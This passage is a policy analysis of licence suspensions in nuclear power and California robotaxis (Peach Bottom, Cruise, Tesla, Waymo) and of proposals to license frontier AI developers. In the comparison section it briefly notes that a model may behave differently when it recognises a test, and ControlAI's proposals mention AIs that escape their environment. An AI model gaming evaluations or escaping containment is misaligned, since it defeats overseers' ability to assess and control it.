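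The company kept its licence but could not use it until the NRC approved a plan to run the plant safely. It submitted its first plan in August 1987. In October the NRC's staff refused to review it further, because the company had not dealt with its inability to find and correct its own problems. The company tried again, this time with new leadership. The chairman and the president both retired in March 1988. Their successors took charge of a separate nuclear division, which no longer shared engineers and maintenance staff with the company's coal and hydroelectric plants, and they put a vice president at the site. According to notes filed with *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* (Stello, 1988), about half of the new managers came from outside, and the company began to promote people for performance instead of seniority. It also gave the operators less comfortable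 chairs and retrained them.

The NRC accepted the plan in October 1988, and the commissioners voted 3–0 in April 1989 to let the plant restart. The company got its permission back in stages. Unit 2 could run at up to 35% of full power from 26 April and 70% from 28 June, according to the NRC's *Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance*. It reached full power in September, and the NRC lifted the remaining requirements of the order on 5 October. Unit 3 stayed shut until December, more than two and a half years after the order.

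### The fine and the closure

The *Los Angeles Times* put the cost of the closure to the company at about $250 million, including plant modifications, replacement electricity and its share of a $1.25 million fine. The fine was the largest since Congress gave the agency the power to impose them in 1969, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million*. The closure cost about 200 times as much, or roughly a third of a million dollars a day, so the fine equalled less than four days of closure. In a 1989 report, GAO counted $485,000 in fines on Peach Bottom between 1970 and 1987, equal to about a day and a half of closure.

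The $250 million probably overstates the cost of the sanction, because some of the modifications might have happened anyway and Unit 2 would have been off for part of the time to refuel. But the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission (1987) estimated that replacement power for April 1987 alone cost $5.85 million, more than four times the fine, although the company disputed the amount. The company also said that it would not try to recover from customers the replacement costs due solely to the NRC's order. This matters because a utility that can pass the whole cost of a suspension to its customers has little reason to fear one.

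The NRC imposed the fine in August 1988, when the plant had been shut for more than 16 months. Its staff thought the shutdown should already have sent a "clear message", but wanted to add to its cost to further deter this company and others. The fine raised that cost by about half of one per cent.

The operators held personal licences, which the NRC considered revoking. It decided not to because the operators had completed retraining and admitted what they had done, managers had allowed the practice to spread, and the plant needed the operators' experience. Instead, it fined all but the newest operators, mostly between $500 and $1,000 each. But the shift superintendents' licences ended automatically because the company had removed them from licensed duties.

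Becker's idea of a company weighing gains against punishments doesn't fit this case very well, because Philadelphia Electric had little to gain from sleeping operators and its senior managers may not have known about them. The suspension worked more directly, by stopping the company from running a plant it was managing badly and giving it a costly reason to reorganise before restarting. A fine of any plausible size would probably not have done the same. Peach Bottom also shows that violations can go undetected even with resident inspectors. Operators had been sleeping on duty for at least five months, and the NRC acted only after a tip.

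### Why the NRC so rarely closes a plant

GAO counted five operating plants that the regulator had ordered shut in the 25 years to 1987. The other four closed in March 1979, when the NRC found that a faulty computer program had understated earthquake loads on their pipes. All five reactors at these four plants later restarted. In November 1981 the NRC's *Order Suspending License* withdrew permission for fuel loading and low-power tests at Diablo Canyon, a new plant in California, two months after the NRC had granted it. The NRC also kept the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island shut for six years after the 1979 accident at the plant's other reactor. Lochbaum, writing in 2016, knew of no shutdown order for safety reasons after the one at Peach Bottom. The NRC seems never to have revoked an operating power reactor's licence as a punishment.

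These small numbers could mean that the threat works. Before the NRC orders a plant to close, its staff talk to the owner and may demand that it show why the plant should stay open. An NRC official told GAO that some owners shut their plants at that point. The NRC also controls restarts. Lochbaum counted 52 times that an American reactor had been off for a year or longer, and the owner often had to finish a list of repairs before the NRC would let it run again. So the NRC has used its power over licences far more often than it has ordered plants to close.

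But the NRC has also let plants run when it had good reason to close them. GAO looked at five plants with long records of serious safety problems. Four of them shut down without an order from the NRC, because the owner closed the plant or an accident made it impossible to keep running. One was Davis-Besse in Ohio. The NRC recommended an extra cooling-water pump there in 1979, but the owner did not agree to install one until 1984. It still had not done so in June 1985, when a series of failures disabled the existing pumps. In 1986 a congressional committee asked the NRC's five commissioners what would count as an undue risk, and they could not agree. One thought the NRC should have closed Davis-Besse before the failures, and another could not name any incident at any plant in 1985 that posed an undue risk.

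In 2001 the NRC suspected that nozzles in the lids of vulnerable reactors, including Davis-Besse, might be leaking, and told the owners to inspect them by the end of the year. This meant shutting the reactor, and Davis-Besse's owner wanted to wait for its refuelling stop the following April. The NRC's staff drafted a shutdown order, then shelved it. When the owner closed the plant in February 2002, workers found severe corrosion in the lid. According to Lochbaum, the NRC concluded that no American reactor had come closer to a meltdown since Three Mile Island. Repairs took 25 months, and the NRC fined the owner $5.45 million.

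In 2004 GAO, in another report titled *Nuclear Regulation*, recommended guidance on when to close a plant, as it had in 1987. The NRC (2004) rejected the recommendation, replying that its technical specifications and other rules already covered when owners must shut down in the vast majority of situations. That is probably true of a broken generator, but much less true of suspected corrosion or a complacent workforce, where someone at the agency has to decide to act without a clear rule while the owner insists that the plant is safe. The rarity of orders is therefore weak evidence that companies are obeying, and Davis-Besse suggests that it was at least partly due to the NRC's reluctance to issue them.

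### How the benefits of a reactor count

The Atomic Energy Act requires a licensed plant to provide "adequate protection" to public health and safety. In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1987), a federal appeals court held that the NRC may not consider cost when it decides what adequate protection requires. The NRC may consider cost when it wants to go beyond that level. Under its "backfit rule", it can normally require such a change to an existing plant only if the change would substantially improve safety and be worth its cost.

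The NRC gives the value of a reactor's electricity little weight in its safety decision, although it considers the need for power in a separate environmental review. A reactor must meet the NRC's safety standard, and it gets no credit for being safer than the coal plant it would replace. In the earlier expected-value example, the licensing test let through 81 units of benefit and 20 of harm, and a regulator that counted only the harm would refuse every application.

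Critics add that the regulator's incentives push it the same way. If it approves a plant that melts down, Congress will want to know who signed the licence. If its delays end a project and a coal plant keeps running, people may die from the air pollution, but nobody can identify them, and no one at the agency will have to explain their deaths. Officials will therefore tend to ask for one more study even when they are trying to be fair.

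The 1979 closures are a good test of this criticism. Harold Denton, the NRC official responsible, told reporters that he thought an earthquake was unlikely to break a major pipe and leave a reactor without cooling, but he closed the plants because they did not meet the regulations. Devanney, an advocate of nuclear power, points out in the post *without regard to economic and social* that staff at one of the plants had found the software fault and reported it themselves. To someone who counts costs, closing five reactors over a risk that the regulator considered low looks like a mistake, and it may discourage other engineers from reporting faults. Lochbaum saw the closures as proof that there had once been a real nuclear safety regulator. The two sides disagree mainly about whether a regulator should relax a safety rule when the particular risk seems small. Denton could not be sure how large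 the risk was until the owners had redone the calculations.

Other critics think the NRC has been too lenient with the industry. The Project on Government Oversight's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) blamed the NRC as well as the industry for years of delay in fixing known safety problems, and reported that many observers thought the industry had captured its regulator. Both criticisms could be right, because they are mostly about different plants. Refusing or delaying a proposed reactor is easy because it has no customers yet, whereas closing a working one means finding replacement power and facing an owner with a lot to lose.

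In 1981, before Diablo Canyon had sold any electricity, the NRC suspended the plant's licence over errors in its earthquake design, and did not clear it for full power until 1984. Decades later, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Nuclear Safety Report 2013* (2019), the NRC let the plant operate with unresolved earthquake problems similar to those for which it had closed other plants.

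An agency can also withdraw permission from an existing plant for reasons that have little to do with safety or benefits. In 2022 the NRC cut about 20 years from the renewed licences of Peach Bottom and Turkey Point, a Florida plant. The Breakthrough Institute's *NRC revises previously issued subsequent license renewal for existing nuclear power plants* stresses that the NRC had found no new technical danger. The problem was the wording of a general environmental study. Neither plant had to close, since the shortened licences still ran into the 2030s.

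### The push for faster licences

Congress responded to the first group of critics with the ADVANCE Act, which President Biden signed in July 2024. The act required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power or its benefits to society. It also cut review fees for developers of advanced reactors, but kept the adequate protection standard.

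President Trump went much further in May 2025 with Executive Order 14300, which accused the NRC of trying to guard against remote risks without proper regard for the costs. It called for a final decision within 18 months on an application to build and operate a new reactor, and within a year on an application to keep an existing one running. It told the NRC to propose a wholesale revision of its regulations within nine months and finish it by November 2026. It also told the agency to reconsider its assumption that even very small doses of radiation carry some risk, and to limit the design changes it demands once construction has begun.

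The NRC gave this work high priority. During a lapse in government funding, it announced on its page for *§ 2.200 Scope of subpart* that activities under the order would continue alongside critical safety work. In December 2025 its staff finished the safety review for TerraPower's proposed reactor in Wyoming, about 18 months after accepting the application and ahead of the original schedule. One fast review doesn't show that the staff can review every design that quickly without missing something. After the first year of the reforms, the NRC could still begin proceedings to modify, suspend or revoke a licence under the July 2026 version of eCFR's *§ 2.202 Orders*.

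Defenders of the older approach doubt that licensing was the main obstacle. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia received their licences in 2012 but were not both in service until 2024, after construction problems helped push the cost above $30 billion. Defenders also argue that strict safety rules protect the benefits of nuclear power, because a bad accident can turn a country against every reactor it has. Japan shut its whole fleet after Fukushima. I think an 18-month limit helps good applicants only if the NRC can still refuse bad ones when the time runs out.

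The regulator may also lack independence. NRC commissioners serve fixed terms so that they can make unpopular decisions, but in June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a commissioner and former chairman, before his term ended. A commissioner whom the president can dismiss at any time may hesitate to close a plant that the White House wants open. An AI regulator would face the same problem if its government saw the country's leading developers as national assets.

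### How far the comparison with AI goes

Peach Bottom supports Graham's basic idea. Losing permission to operate changed the company after years of notices and fines had failed to. The NRC spent 8,154 hours inspecting the plant in the eleven months to June 1989, roughly the work of five full-time people. An AI agency could do that much inspection for a handful of frontier developers if it could hire people with the right skills.

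The NRC, however, knew exactly what it was closing, and its inspectors could watch from the control room. Nobody could carry a working copy of Unit 3 to another country, as somebody could with a frontier model's weights. Data centres are more like reactors, since they are large, fixed and hard to hide.

Nuclear engineers also have decades of experience with pumps, pipes and radiation, and can write much of what they know into a licence as numbers. Nobody can yet write a similar specification for a safe frontier model. Tests can show that a model can do something dangerous, but they are much worse at showing that it can't or won't, partly because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. An AI regulator would often have grounds for suspicion but no measurement to confirm or rule it out, as the NRC's staff did at Davis-Besse in 2001.

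This difference is smaller than it appears, because the breach at Peach Bottom was operators sleeping on duty, not a number exceeding a limit. A sleeping operator is as easy to recognise as a missing report or a refused inspection. An AI licence could similarly require a developer to keep a human on duty to watch a system's monitors. A regulator could enforce that condition now, while researchers work on better tests of the models themselves.

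Suspension would also affect an AI developer differently. When Peach Bottom reopened after two years, its electricity was as useful as before. A frontier model that spent two years off the market would be obsolete, so a suspension of that length would amount to revocation. A developer could lose its lead in even a few months. An AI regulator could therefore deter developers by threatening much shorter suspensions than the NRC's, but a mistaken suspension would also do more damage.

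## Robotaxis in California: a permit suspended and a licence threatened

In October 2023 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended the permits of Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that ran driverless taxis in San Francisco, and Cruise never got them back. Two years later the DMV threatened to stop Tesla from selling cars in the state for 30 days, and Tesla changed its advertising before the ban took effect. In November 2026 the DMV used a milder power against Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, barring its driverless cars from freeways but still allowing them on ordinary streets. All three companies build AI systems that drive cars, which makes them a closer comparison to frontier AI than nuclear reactors are.

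### Four permissions

The DMV calls its licences for autonomous vehicles permits, and it issues three kinds. The first lets a company test with a safety driver at the wheel, the second lets it test without one, and the third, a deployment permit, lets it offer the cars to the public. To charge passengers, a company also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates ride-hailing.

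Few companies reach the later permit stages. The California Assembly Transportation Committee counted 36 companies with a permit to test with a driver and six that had received a permit to test without a driver. Only three, including Cruise and Waymo, had ever received a deployment permit for cars with no human driver.

Each stage gives the regulator evidence for the next decision. Under DMV rules adopted in April 2026, a company must complete 50,000 miles of testing at each phase, or 500,000 for heavy vehicles, and present a safety case before it can deploy. The permits also cover particular roads and conditions, so a company needs new approval to expand. Waymo told the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) that the DMV had approved a larger area for it on 21 November 2025. The CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved the matching passenger safety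 plan on 14 August 2026, almost nine months after the DMV's approval.

The two agencies do not always agree on how quickly robotaxis should expand. In August 2023 the CPUC let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. According to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney applauds DMV decision* (2023), the city had asked the CPUC to set safety requirements first and to expand the service in steps. About a week after the vote, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet while it investigated. Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 by night, and was still running this smaller fleet at the time of the crash that ended its business.

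### The crash and the video

At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against the light. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car, and the Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car braked hard, hit her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the crash as a side collision and tried to pull the car out of traffic, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour. She survived with serious injuries.

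Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what Cruise had told regulators. The firm's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with the CPUC, draws on more than 205,000 documents and interviews with 88 current or former staff and contractors. The lawyers interviewed no regulators, and their clients were the companies under investigation, so their conclusions about anyone's intentions call for some caution. Their chronology, which reflects badly on Cruise, is more reliable because much of it comes from messages employees wrote at the time.

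A Cruise engineer told colleagues about the dragging at 3:45 a.m. By the time the company met officials later that morning, more than 100 employees knew. But Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with news stories that blamed their car for the first collision, which the Nissan had caused. "We are under siege," one executive wrote. They showed journalists a clip that stopped just before the Cruise car hit the woman. For officials, they planned to play a 45-second video of the whole accident and answer any questions, but nobody planned to mention the dragging unless an official asked.

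| Who | What Cruise showed on 3 October | When they had the full video |
|---|---|---|
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) | The full video, according to Cruise, over a poor internet connection | Within hours |
| DMV | The full video, according to Cruise, over a poor connection; footage that ended at the first stop, according to the DMV | 13 October |
| CPUC | Nothing. Cruise says it offered the video by phone, and the CPUC's analyst denies it | 19 October |
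| San Francisco's transport, police and fire departments | The full video, several times, with no connection problems | Saw it on 3 October |

The city's officials noticed the second movement at once and asked about it. One Cruise employee, who first saw the full video in that meeting, compared the moment to a "jolt of lightning". The DMV's staff are therefore unlikely to have missed it if they saw the same footage clearly, although Cruise employees recalled that some of the DMV's staff had looked away in shock. Quinn Emanuel could not establish from the computer records which video the DMV saw. This hardly matters, because Cruise knew about the dragging and did not tell the DMV.

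The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency, and on 10 October it asked Cruise for footage from all nine cameras. Three days later Cruise showed officials a longer video from six cameras, without the angles that showed the dragging best. The officials insisted on the 45-second version, and Cruise uploaded it that day. At a meeting on 16 October, the officials accused the company of misleading them.

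### The suspension

On the morning of 24 October, Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, phoned the DMV's director to ask for another way to settle the matter, a call he later described as a "Hail Mary". A colleague set out to beg another official for one more day. At 10:28 the DMV emailed Cruise its order and announced it to the public.

The order suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, but the company could continue testing with safety drivers. The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists four legal grounds. The DMV considered the cars unsafe for public use and dangerous enough to require an immediate halt. It also found that Cruise had misrepresented safety information and that an omission by the company had made its testing an unreasonable risk.

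The suspension had no end date. The California DMV (2023) gave Cruise 60 days to request a hearing, but a request would not pause the suspension. To regain its permits, Cruise had to explain what caused the accident, show that it had tested a remedy, and explain why it had not shared complete footage at the start.

SiliconANGLE (2024) argued that one accident should not have been enough for a suspension, and Vogt similarly asked the DMV's director whether a company should lose its permit over a crash that a human driver had started. The objection is fair about the first collision, but the DMV acted on what the car did afterwards and on what the company failed to say about it. Another Cruise car might have made the same mistake that night, since they all ran the same software.

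The timing is harder to defend. The DMV had the full video on 13 October and let Cruise's cars drive for another 11 days before deciding that public safety required an immediate suspension. If it could wait that long, it could probably have given Cruise a few days' notice and a chance to reply, which is roughly what federal law requires of federal agencies in ordinary cases. Alternatively, it could have ordered the cars off the road on the 13th and heard the company's explanation afterwards.

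Within three days of the order, Cruise also stopped its driverless cars in every other state. In November, within about five weeks of the crash, it recalled 950 vehicles and announced a software update that would have kept the car still after the collision. Regaining the DMV's trust was much harder than fixing the software. Vogt and his co-founder Daniel Kan resigned in November, and in December the company cut 900 jobs, about a quarter of its workforce. Smart Cities Dive reported that by late January, 11 employees involved in the briefings had left, and the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission had opened investigations. GM blamed poor leadership at Cruise. *GM admits to 'numerous' failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle* (Welch, 2024) reports that GM hoped this admission would help get the cars back on the road.

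### The fines and the end of Cruise

Cruise paid three fines in 2024. The CPUC settled for $112,500 in June, after Cruise first offered $75,000. NHTSA fined the company $1.5 million in September because it had omitted the dragging from its crash reports. In November, Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine and admitted that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. Quinn Emanuel had found no evidence that anyone intended to deceive regulators. It attributed the incomplete federal reports to lawyers who misunderstood the rules and left most of the work to a paralegal.

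The fines came to about $2.1 million, equal to roughly seven hours of Cruise's ordinary losses in 2023, when it lost $2.7 billion. GM also recorded about half a billion dollars of restructuring costs at Cruise that year, mostly because the company had stopped operating and had to shrink. Those costs were more than 200 times the fines, about the same ratio as between the cost of closing Peach Bottom and the fine there.

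On 10 December 2024, GM announced that it would stop funding robotaxis and move Cruise's engineers to driver-assistance features for its own cars. GM had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise since 2016. Most of that paid for development before the crash, so the total doesn't show what the suspension cost.

It is unclear how much the suspension contributed to GM's exit. The DMV's order applied only to cars operating in California without a driver. NHTSA had opened its own investigation eight days earlier and would probably have pressed for a recall anyway. GM said it was leaving because scaling up the business would take too much time and money and because competition was increasing. Ford and Volkswagen had closed their joint driverless-car company, Argo AI, in October 2022 without any regulator forcing them to. Even without the crash, GM might have given up on a subsidiary that was losing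 billions a year.

Still, Cruise was preparing to expand in San Francisco and several other cities in the autumn of 2023, and the suspension halted those plans. Waymo grew over the next year, so part of the competition that GM complained about resulted from Cruise's absence. Most likely, GM was already uneasy about the cost, and the suspension and the deception together made it unwilling to continue.

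Cruise earned very little from fares, so losing them did little harm. Its permit was valuable because GM expected large profits years later and was willing to fund Cruise until then. When GM lost confidence, that value disappeared, although the DMV had never revoked anything. A regulator that sets the length of a suspension can't control how investors react to it, so it may impose a much heavier sanction than it intended. Any AI developer that depends on outside money would face the same risk.

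The software engineer Dan Luu, who wrote a summary of the Quinn Emanuel report, thought the behaviour it condemned was normal in the technology industry and probably more open than that of most large technology companies. If he is right, Cruise's executives brought the technology industry's habits into one where a regulator expects companies to volunteer bad news. Many AI developers also come from the technology industry. The DMV's suspension made it very clear to other robotaxi companies that withholding information could get their permits suspended, though nobody can tell what they have disclosed as a result.

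### Tesla and the word "Autopilot"

Tesla sells driver-assistance features that steer, brake and accelerate while a human supervises. Because the human remains responsible, cars with these features don't need the permits that Cruise held. But the DMV also licenses everyone who makes or sells cars in California, and it used those licences to challenge Tesla's advertising.

The California Department of Motor Vehicles objected to the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and to a claim on Tesla's website that the system was designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The cars could not do this, and drivers who believed they could might stop watching the road.

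The DMV filed its accusations against Tesla in July 2022. Its later announcements give the date as November 2023, but the case must have begun earlier, because the California DMV's *In the Matter of the Accusation Against Tesla Inc* describes a dealer licence that was still due to expire on 31 October 2022. Transport Topics' *California Set to Suspend Tesla Sales Over Autopilot* explains that, to discipline a licence holder, the DMV often needs a ruling from an administrative law judge, who hears evidence from both sides. The hearing took place over five days in July 2025.

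Tesla argued that the DMV had known about "Autopilot" since 2014 and "Full Self-Driving" since 2016. Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026) called this defence brazen. It is a poor excuse for misleading customers, but it draws attention to how long the DMV had tolerated the names. The judge sided with the DMV and wrote that "Autopilot" followed "a long but unlawful tradition" of using ambiguity to mislead consumers.

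On 20 November 2025 the judge proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturer and dealer licences for 30 days each. The proposal became public on 16 December, when the DMV adopted the judge's findings but softened the penalty, according to its *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). The DMV permanently stayed the suspension of the manufacturer licence, so it would never take effect. It gave Tesla 60 days to deal with "Autopilot" before the 30-day suspension of the dealer licence would begin.

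On 17 February 2026 the California DMV announced in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) that Tesla had stopped using the word "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would keep both licences. Tesla had already renamed the other product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" while the case was pending. But it did not accept that it had done wrong. Konnath (2026) reported in *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser* that Tesla had asked a Los Angeles court to throw out the DMV's order, which the company said "wrongfully and baselessly" called it a false advertiser.

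The threat worked because a suspension would have hurt Tesla much more than dropping a word from its advertisements. Californians registered about 200,000 new Teslas in 2024, so a month without sales would have affected around 17,000 cars, even if many buyers had simply waited. Tesla also had every reason to expect the suspension, because the DMV had set a date and finished the legal work. Other pressures may have helped, including a Florida jury's decision in August 2025 that Tesla should pay about $243 million over a fatal crash involving Autopilot. But Tesla had used the word for more than a decade, and it acted when the DMV's deadline arrived.

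The case is weaker evidence that threatening a licence can enforce expensive demands. If the DMV had told Tesla to disable the features, the company might have preferred to lose a month of sales or keep litigating. The DMV also dropped its stronger threat, to suspend Tesla's manufacturer's licence, before the company had done anything about "Autopilot". That suspension could have stopped a factory in Fremont with about 20,000 workers, who had no say in the marketing. Mui and Nieves (2025), in *California DMV gives Tesla more time after judge calls for suspending sales*, describe the department as having spared Tesla in the hope that it would correct its claims.

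Tesla had three years and a five-day hearing before it faced a suspension, while Cruise had three weeks and no hearing. Some of that difference is justified, because a car that drags a pedestrian is a more immediate danger than a misleading name. But for most of those three years Tesla went on selling cars under the names the DMV considered dangerous, so it had little reason to hurry. AI products change much faster than cars. In three and a half years, a developer could release and retire several generations of models before a judge ruled on the first.

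### Restrictions short of suspension

California now has more options between a warning and a suspension. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced rules that let the department limit the size of a company's fleet and where, how fast and in what weather its cars may drive. Police can also send a company a formal notice when one of its cars breaks a traffic law. Local emergency officials can tell companies to keep their cars out of an area, and cars already inside must start leaving within two minutes. A company that ignores such an instruction risks having its permit restricted or suspended. According to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), the CPUC's separate requirements for robotaxis have not changed.

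The DMV justified the new powers on the general grounds of public safety, transparency and accountability. Its experience with Cruise suggests a more specific reason. In August 2023 the DMV asked Cruise to reduce its fleet, and Cruise agreed. A company under less pressure might have refused, and the DMV would have had to either back down or suspend a permit. The power to order a reduction makes a regulator less dependent on a company's goodwill and gives it an option between a request and a suspension.

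On 18 May 2026, Waymo's cars drove into active construction zones on freeways. The company, which belongs to Google's parent Alphabet, paused its freeway rides across the country and recalled thousands of cars for a software fix. NHTSA had recorded 13 such cases in Phoenix and San Francisco in April and May, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Halts Freeway Rides After Crackdown by California DMV* (2026). California's DMV also imposed restrictions, and Waymo returned to the freeways in late July.

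The fix did not work. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, three Waymo cars entered a closed stretch of US Route 101 south of San Francisco on 5 November, and the next day another tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Nobody was hurt. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. The DMV's spokesman told KQED, in *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept driving into places where people were working.

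To return to the freeways, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). There is no deadline, and in the meantime Waymo can carry passengers on surface streets and test on freeways with a trained specialist at the wheel. Like Cruise in 2023, Waymo extended the halt to other states, where the DMV has no authority. A licence in one large market can evidently change what a company does elsewhere, at least when all its cars run the same software.

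The restriction was narrower than the order against Cruise and matched the problem better. It removed Waymo's cars from the roads where they had failed but left the rest of the service running. Waymo provides more than half a million trips a week across all its cities, and suspending all its Californian permits would have stranded many of those passengers. The DMV might well have hesitated to do that over incidents that injured no one. Far fewer people relied on Cruise, because by the time of its suspension it had agreed to run no more than 150 driverless cars at once in San Francisco.

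A milder sanction also leaves more risk. After the first round of restrictions and repairs, Waymo's cars were back on the freeways for a little over three months before they drove into another closure. With construction workers on the road, one of those incidents could have killed someone. The DMV had accepted an inadequate correction, and it learned this from how the cars performed in traffic rather than from a test. The same gradual approach would be much riskier if a single failure could kill thousands.

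### The safety lost during a suspension

If driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, taking them off the road may lead to more injuries. Waymo claims that its cars have 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers and 95% fewer serious crashes. If human drivers on the same streets had four injury crashes per million miles, an 82% reduction would prevent about 3.3 of them. Suspending a fleet that drives a million miles a week would then lead to about three more injury crashes a week, assuming human drivers replaced every trip.

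Human drivers would not replace every robotaxi trip, because some passengers would take a train or stay at home. The safety figures are also the company's own, and they average over all its driving, so they are weak evidence about closed freeways at night. Even the narrower restriction adds some risk, though, because human drivers crash less per mile on freeways than on city streets, and a robotaxi that avoids the freeway takes longer and passes more pedestrians. The DMV did not publish an estimate of this risk when it restricted Waymo, and it did not mention the benefits of driverless cars in its order against Cruise.

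An average safety record can also hide the risk to people who didn't choose to ride in a robotaxi, such as a construction worker behind a barrier. When a human drives into a work zone, the state can take that driver off the road, but a fault in Waymo's software is present in every car until the company corrects it. In one incident on Route 101, three cars made the same mistake. This is a good reason to restrict a whole fleet even when its average record is better than that of human drivers, provided the regulator lifts the restriction soon after the company proves it has corrected the fault.

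Nobody can say with any confidence how much safety was lost when Cruise's permit was suspended. The company said its cars had driven more than five million miles before one injured a pedestrian. About 1.3 people die on American roads per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would be expected to cause about 0.06 deaths over five million miles. A fleet ten times as dangerous would still have had a roughly even chance of killing nobody. Cruise's cars had therefore driven too few miles to show whether they caused fewer deaths per mile than human drivers. The DMV had to judge them largely from the details of individual crashes, which it depended on Cruise to report.

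## Proposals to license the developers of frontier AI

California could suspend Cruise's permits because state law already barred companies from running driverless cars without them. Congress has never passed a similar law for frontier models, although researchers, campaigners and senators have proposed licensing schemes since 2023. The schemes differ mostly over what a developer should need permission to do: run a large data centre, train a model, release it, or build a product on it.

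### The early designs

Anderljung and colleagues published their proposal in July 2023. The 24 co-authors included academics and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They called for safety standards, reporting rules that would let officials see what developers were doing, and a way to make developers comply. To secure compliance, they suggested "licensing the deployment and potentially the development of frontier AI". This left open whether development should also require a licence, and licensing proposals still differ on that point.

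A regulator that licenses deployment can test a finished model, much as it would test a medicine. But by then the developer may have spent a billion dollars on training and will fight hard against a refusal. The developer may also already be using the model internally, or thieves may have stolen it. A regulator that licenses development avoids these problems but has to judge a model that doesn't exist yet.

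The paper's rules would cover models that *could* have dangerous capabilities, whether or not anyone had found them, because such capabilities can appear unexpectedly. The authors suggested starting with models trained with some very large amount of compute, and admitted that their definition was too imprecise for regulation. Before release, the developer would assess whether the model could do dangerous things and whether people could control it, and outside experts would check the work. The authors thought that in many cases the model should then be released with safeguards. If someone later discovered a new danger, the developer would repeat the assessment, and a licensing agency could then tighten its conditions or withdraw permission.

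Senators Blumenthal and Hawley, who had led the May 2023 hearing, released a framework that September. Companies would need a licence from an independent body to develop sophisticated general-purpose models like GPT-4, or models for risky uses such as facial recognition. To keep the licence, they would have to manage risks, test models before release and report incidents, and the body could audit them. In May, Hawley had preferred lawsuits to agencies, but the framework provided for both.

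In *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, Smith (2024), an analyst at the RAND Corporation, gave advice on the details that such a framework leaves out. Smith used Microsoft and OpenAI to show how each stage of making a model could have its own licence. Microsoft would need one for the data centres where OpenAI trains its models, and OpenAI would need a second to train a model there and a third to offer it to customers. Alternatively, an agency could license only deployment, but refuse permission if the developer had trained the model carelessly. Developers would then have a reason to take care at the earlier stages, but only if they wanted to release the model.

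Smith thought that rules that covered only deployment could miss risks that arise during training. For example, a rival country could steal a model from a badly protected data centre before any regulator had seen it. He therefore wanted licence conditions on security, on regular testing during and after training, and on monitoring how people use the model.

The Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, a model bill from 2024, put similar ideas into statutory language. In *RTFB*, the blogger thezvi describes the bill's proposed Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, with rules on permits, hardware monitoring, liability and emergency powers.

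### ControlAI's three licences

ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, proposes a more detailed scheme in *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*. The AI safety institutes that several governments have set up would become independent regulators, each issuing three kinds of licence.

| Licence | Who needs it | What the holder must do |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers of models that take more than 10^25 operations to train | Present detailed plans for reducing risks, including how to shut down a system that poses an unacceptable one |
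| Compute | Cloud providers and data centres that can perform more than 10^17 operations a second | Track their hardware and verify who their customers are |
| Application | Developers who build on a licensed model | Show that their changes still comply with the safety rules; approval is automatic if the changes add no significant capabilities |

ControlAI's compute licence would cover many universities and medium-sized companies that could not train a frontier model in any reasonable time. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip since 2022, performs about 10^15 operations a second, so about 100 of them would reach the compute threshold. At full speed, those 100 chips would need more than three years to train a model with 10^25 operations. To finish in 100 days, with chips working at a realistic 40% of their maximum speed, a developer would need about 2,900.

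One reason to set the threshold so low is that a developer could otherwise avoid attention by spreading one training run over many small sites. But the regulator would then have to supervise many data centres that pose little danger. A general permit would probably suit most of them.

ControlAI also wants four prohibitions, which would apply even to models below the thresholds. Nobody could build an AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks, improves or develops other AIs, or can break out of its designated environment. Nor could anyone build an AI without a safety case for its dangerous capabilities. (The American version of the paper mistakenly forbids systems unless a safety case *cannot* be made.) If a developer broke a prohibition, the regulator could take away its licences, delete its AI systems and pursue criminal charges. A separate board could order the shutdown of a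 model or application.

ControlAI mentions no fines or warnings to go with these strong powers. A regulator without milder penalties might do nothing about a late report or a sloppy customer check, because deleting a company's models would be far too harsh.

The American edition of ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* adapts the scheme to the US government. A panel of commissioners with staggered terms, and nearly equal numbers from each party, would lead the agency. It could fund itself with fees from the companies it regulates, as the FDA partly does. A company seeking an application licence would have to declare the purpose and sector, so that it could not get a general-purpose model approved for one harmless use and then sell it to hospitals.

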